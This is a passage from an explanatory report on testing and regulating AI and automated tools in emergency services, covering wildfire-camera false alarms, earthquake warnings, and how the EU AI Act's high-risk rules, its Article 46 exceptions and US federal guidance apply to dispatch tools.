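| Warn in stages | 144 for watchers, far fewer for crews | None for watchers, about 2 minutes for crews | A burst of alarms overloads the watchers |

A second camera looks by far the best, with one false alarm about every 70 days, but only because the calculation assumes the two cameras' errors are independent. If fog that triggers a false alarm on one camera also triggers one on the other 10% of the time, the agency is back to 14 false alarms a day. A different kind of sensor would share fewer weaknesses with the first camera. Fog that looks like smoke doesn't trigger a weather satellite that detects heat, but the satellite may need several minutes for its next image and can miss a small fire or one hidden by cloud. The agency could recover some of the missed fires by accepting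 either a second camera or the satellite as confirmation.

The delay from a higher threshold is harder to predict, because it depends on how fast the smoke grows. Byrsell and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in the Swedish study of emergency calls, where their model recognized cardiac arrests sooner when they let it raise more false alarms. A fire agency could measure the trade-off by replaying recordings of past fires at several thresholds and noting when each alarm would have sounded. It would also need recordings of days without fires, which Ide and Yang's smoke tests lacked.

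With staged warnings, an agency doesn't have to choose one threshold for every response. A weak alarm might only turn a second camera toward the smoke, which uses almost no resources. Dispatchers would send a fire engine once a watcher confirmed the alarm, and an evacuation would require a report from the crew or strong evidence from several sensors. Responders used the damage maps similarly after the 2024 hurricanes, inspecting roads marked as damaged before acting on the label. If a fire is spreading too fast to wait for the crew's report, the incident commander needs the authority to skip a stage.

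### When nobody has time to check

Earthquake warnings leave too little time for a person to review each alert. The most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometers a second, so they reach a city 100 km away after about 29 seconds. If the system takes 10 seconds to detect the earthquake and send the alert, people have 19 seconds to take cover. A 15-second human review would cut that to 4 seconds and expand the radius of the area that gets no warning from 35 km to almost 90 km.

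In January 2018, Japan's automatic earthquake warning system warned the Tokyo region of strong shaking, but only weak shaking followed. Two small earthquakes had struck different parts of the country at almost the same moment, and the software treated them as one large earthquake. The system used rules and formulas written by seismologists, not AI, so the false alert is evidence about automation under time pressure rather than about machine learning.

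The Japanese rules already required readings from at least two stations before a public warning. The readings were genuine, but they came from different earthquakes. The same could happen with fire cameras if one picked up a farmer burning leaves and another picked up dust from a quarry. The software has to check that both sensors detected the same event before it counts the second as confirmation.

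People can still contribute before and after such an alert. Engineers can replay years of recordings, including small earthquakes that happened close together, and decide in advance how much evidence justifies an alert. They can also match the automatic response to the harm an error would do. Taking cover under a table for a minute is only slightly disruptive, so a system can recommend it on weak evidence, but an emergency shutdown of a chemical plant should require stronger evidence. After a false alert, staff should be able to send a prepared cancellation within a minute or two, far faster than Hawaii corrected its false missile alert.

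## The evidence that laws and standards demand before use

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for, whether or not a person approves its output. High-risk systems face the Act's heaviest requirements short of a ban. Seattle officials defended the fire department's AI prompts by pointing out that dispatchers make the final decision, but that would not keep a similar tool out of the high-risk class in the EU.

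### Which emergency tools are high-risk in the EU

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. Four concern emergency services: classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, deciding which dispatch comes first, and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

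| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Interprets fire or flood risk in advance, to help commanders position crews | Exempt, because the task is preparatory |
| Shows a commander where the casualties are | Exempt, because it only organizes facts |
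| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts floods or fire spread, with no link to dispatch | Not high-risk |

The Commission planned to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but expects national regulators to follow them.

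Some of these distinctions are narrow. A transcription tool that highlights "not breathing" is outside the class, but one that treats the same words as a sign of cardiac arrest is inside it. CISA describes a tool in Hamilton County, Tennessee, that alerts supervisors to critical incidents when it detects certain keywords, and a European regulator could reasonably classify it either way. Vendors can't avoid the rules by splitting a product in two, because if a transcript feeds a program that ranks calls, the Commission treats the combination as one system.

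General hazard forecasts are not in the high-risk class because they don't decide when or where to send crews. The weather models in the attack experiments therefore don't have to meet any of the Act's high-risk requirements, although an attack that hides a cyclone from the forecast could do far more harm than one misclassified emergency call. The Commission considers how close a system is to the dispatch decision, but not how many people rely on its output.

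The draft's section on emergency services doesn't mention damage maps. A map that only helps a commander understand the scene resembles the exempt casualty display, but that exemption is for "existing and factual information," and a damage label is a model's estimate. Software that used the labels to rank streets for rescue teams would probably be high-risk. Using the labels to decide which families receive disaster aid might also count as high-risk, under a separate entry on eligibility for public benefits.

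### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state in the instructions how accurate it is and which metrics were used. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its behavior, and the article mentions poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

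The article doesn't prescribe particular tests. For an emergency-call tool, a provider could combine several kinds of evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence that could support it | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tests on recorded calls from centers that supplied no training data | Calls during a disaster unlike any in the recordings |
| Robustness to faults | Tests with noise, dropped audio and missing locations, and a proof that the fallback starts | Faults the testers didn't think of |
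| Resistance to attack | Attacks designed for this system, and signatures on its data and model files | A better attack |
| Consistency over time | Monitoring of missed emergencies in operation | Misses that nobody traces back to the call |

"Appropriate" isn't a number, so a provider is free to quote overall accuracy, which can be high even if the tool misses every cardiac arrest. Measuring the share of cardiac arrests the tool catches takes many calls because cardiac arrests are rare. At the rate in the Copenhagen trial, a random sample of 10,000 calls would contain about 66, and if the tool caught 85% of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

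Technical standards are supposed to make the requirement more precise. Regulators presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it follows the corresponding harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their first standard for high-risk systems, published in October 2026, covers quality management. Complying with such a standard can show that a company tests its product in an orderly way, but not how often the product misses a cardiac arrest.

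### When the rules start

The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the rules. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Rules for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation start on August 2, 2028. Some patient-triage software counts as a medical device, so the rules could apply to it eight months later than to a dispatch tool.

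Systems already in use on the start date generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, though the Act's original text set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. An emergency service that buys a dispatch tool in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years without the evidence that a tool launched in 2028 would need.

### The emergency exception

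Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 provides two ways to use a system before that check is complete.

The first exception requires permission in advance. activemind.legal's *Article 46* reproduces the rule that a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, may authorize a specific system before its assessment is finished for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life, health or key infrastructure. The permission is temporary and applies only in that country, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

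The second is for urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to life. A police or civil protection authority may start using a system without permission if it requests permission during or soon after the use. If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop immediately and discard all the outputs. This remedy suits a list of suspects better than a dispatch decision, because an ambulance may already have gone to the wrong address. Read literally, the rule could also require the authority to destroy records that investigators need to find out what went wrong.

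Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a regulator permit the use of a system before its assessment is finished, but only if the regulator concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15. In urgent cases, the system is already running when the regulator decides. Other EU countries and the Commission then have 15 days to object, but the response to most disasters is over by the end of that period.

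For a stand-alone dispatch tool, less independent checking is lost than the word "assessment" suggests, because the provider normally does the assessment itself. What is missing is a complete file of test results, known limits and instructions that the agency could have read before switching the tool on. (Medical devices usually do need an outside assessor, and Article 46 leaves them to the exceptions in their own legislation.)

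The European Commission's *Recital 130*, which explains the Act's exception, argues that rapid access to new technology may be crucial for people's health and safety. For example, suppose 2,000 calls are waiting after an earthquake, 100 of them life-threatening, and 20 call-takers each spend three minutes per call. They need five hours to clear the queue, so if they answer in random order, a life-threatening call waits two and a half hours on average.

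Now suppose software flags 90 of the 100 serious calls and wrongly flags 10% of the minor ones. The call-takers answer the 280 flagged calls first, which takes 42 minutes, so the 90 serious calls among them wait 21 minutes on average. The 10 serious calls that the software missed wait about 2 hours and 50 minutes, roughly 20 minutes longer than they would without it. A mediocre tool is much better than none here, and a tool shortens the average wait for serious calls as long as it flags them more often than minor ones.

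The case against the exception is that nobody knows whether an untested tool does even that. A model trained on routine calls might rank a long, fluent complaint above a few words from someone trapped under rubble. Call-takers would have no experience of its mistakes and little time to notice them. A vendor could also come to rely on the exception to put an unfinished product into service.

An agency without time for a full assessment can sometimes still run a short test. It could replay 100 recorded emergencies and 100 minor calls, which might take minutes if the software can process many at once. If the software flagged 90 of the emergencies and 10 of the minor calls, that would justify using it to order an overloaded queue, but not letting it turn callers away. For floods, earthquakes and other events that agencies expect to recur, it is better to finish the assessment beforehand and keep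 the exception for those they don't expect.

The Act won't require the assessment until December 2027. No emergency service needs the exception for a dispatch tool yet, so there is no record of how regulators apply the exception to such tools.

### US federal rules

In the United States, the main federal rules on government use of AI are in a White House budget office memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which replaced the Biden administration's 2024 version. Federal agencies were still applying the memo's categories in August 2026, when the government's personnel office advised on which hiring tools fall outside them (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026).

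The memo's strictest requirements are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used for safety-critical functions of emergency services or for movements of robots or aircraft that could seriously injure people. An official can overturn this presumption in writing, for example by arguing that the dispatcher's own judgment is the principal basis for the decision. Arguing that a human decides is therefore more effective under the memo than in the EU, although the memo states that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight.

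Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can test it by sending inputs and studying the outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the quality of the data, the expected benefits and the possible harms. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe.

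Small, temporary pilots are exempt from these requirements if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, though the agency must still follow the requirements where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Unlike an Article 46 permission, a waiver can continue indefinitely if the officer renews it every year. But the agency must publish a summary with its reasons, which Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* identifies as an explicit addition to the 2024 rules.

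Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them and found that some had complied, some had reclassified their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the disaster agency FEMA, had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. A critic in a later FedScoop article questioned what had happened with some of those uses between April and July.

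The largest gap is that the memo covers only federal agencies, but cities, counties and states run most 911 centers. The memo would apply to a FEMA damage model but not to Seattle's prompts.

### Guidance for emergency call centers

Local centers can instead use two voluntary guidance documents from NIST, though neither sets a pass mark. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises organizations to measure performance under conditions similar to actual use, document where the results may not apply, and check that the system fails safely outside those conditions. Centers can also use NIST's terminology of attacks as a list of threats to ask vendors about.

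Guidance written for call centers is less specific about testing. Holcomb's *SAFECOM and National Council of Statewide Interoperability Coordinators (NCSWIC) develop Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces CISA's 2025 overview of AI tools, advises centers to evaluate whether a tool works in daily operations, works with other systems and is secure. This advice is sound, but centers still have to decide how many calls to test and how many misses to accept.

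*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, from the professional association APCO International, lists a call for working group members in October 2025 and a first AI summit in June 2026. In September 2026, APCO agreed to put its call-handling protocols into an assistant sold by GovWorx. The partnership gives APCO practical experience, but also an interest in a product that its guidance might cover.

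### One dispatch tool under each set of rules

Suppose a tool listens to emergency calls and recommends which patient should get the next free ambulance.

| Rules | Evidence before use | What could stay unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | The provider's file on accuracy, robustness and security, and the agency's assessment of effects on people's rights | Whether dispatchers make better decisions with the tool |
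| EU, urgent use under Article 46 | None that an outsider has checked | Almost everything, unless the agency runs its own test |
| US federal agency | A realistic test and an impact assessment with an internal reviewer | Resistance to computed attacks, because the memo prescribes no attack test |
| US federal agency with a waiver | A written risk assessment for the waiver | Whatever the waived requirement would have covered |
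| US city or county center | Nothing under the federal memo | Anything that the center and its vendor choose not to test |

None of these rules sets a minimum number of simultaneous calls that the tool must handle. Accuracy tests on recordings would not reveal a shortage of server capacity like the one in Copenhagen. A center could require in its contract, for example, that the vendor replay the busiest hour on record at several times its call volume and report how many recommendations arrived too late to use.
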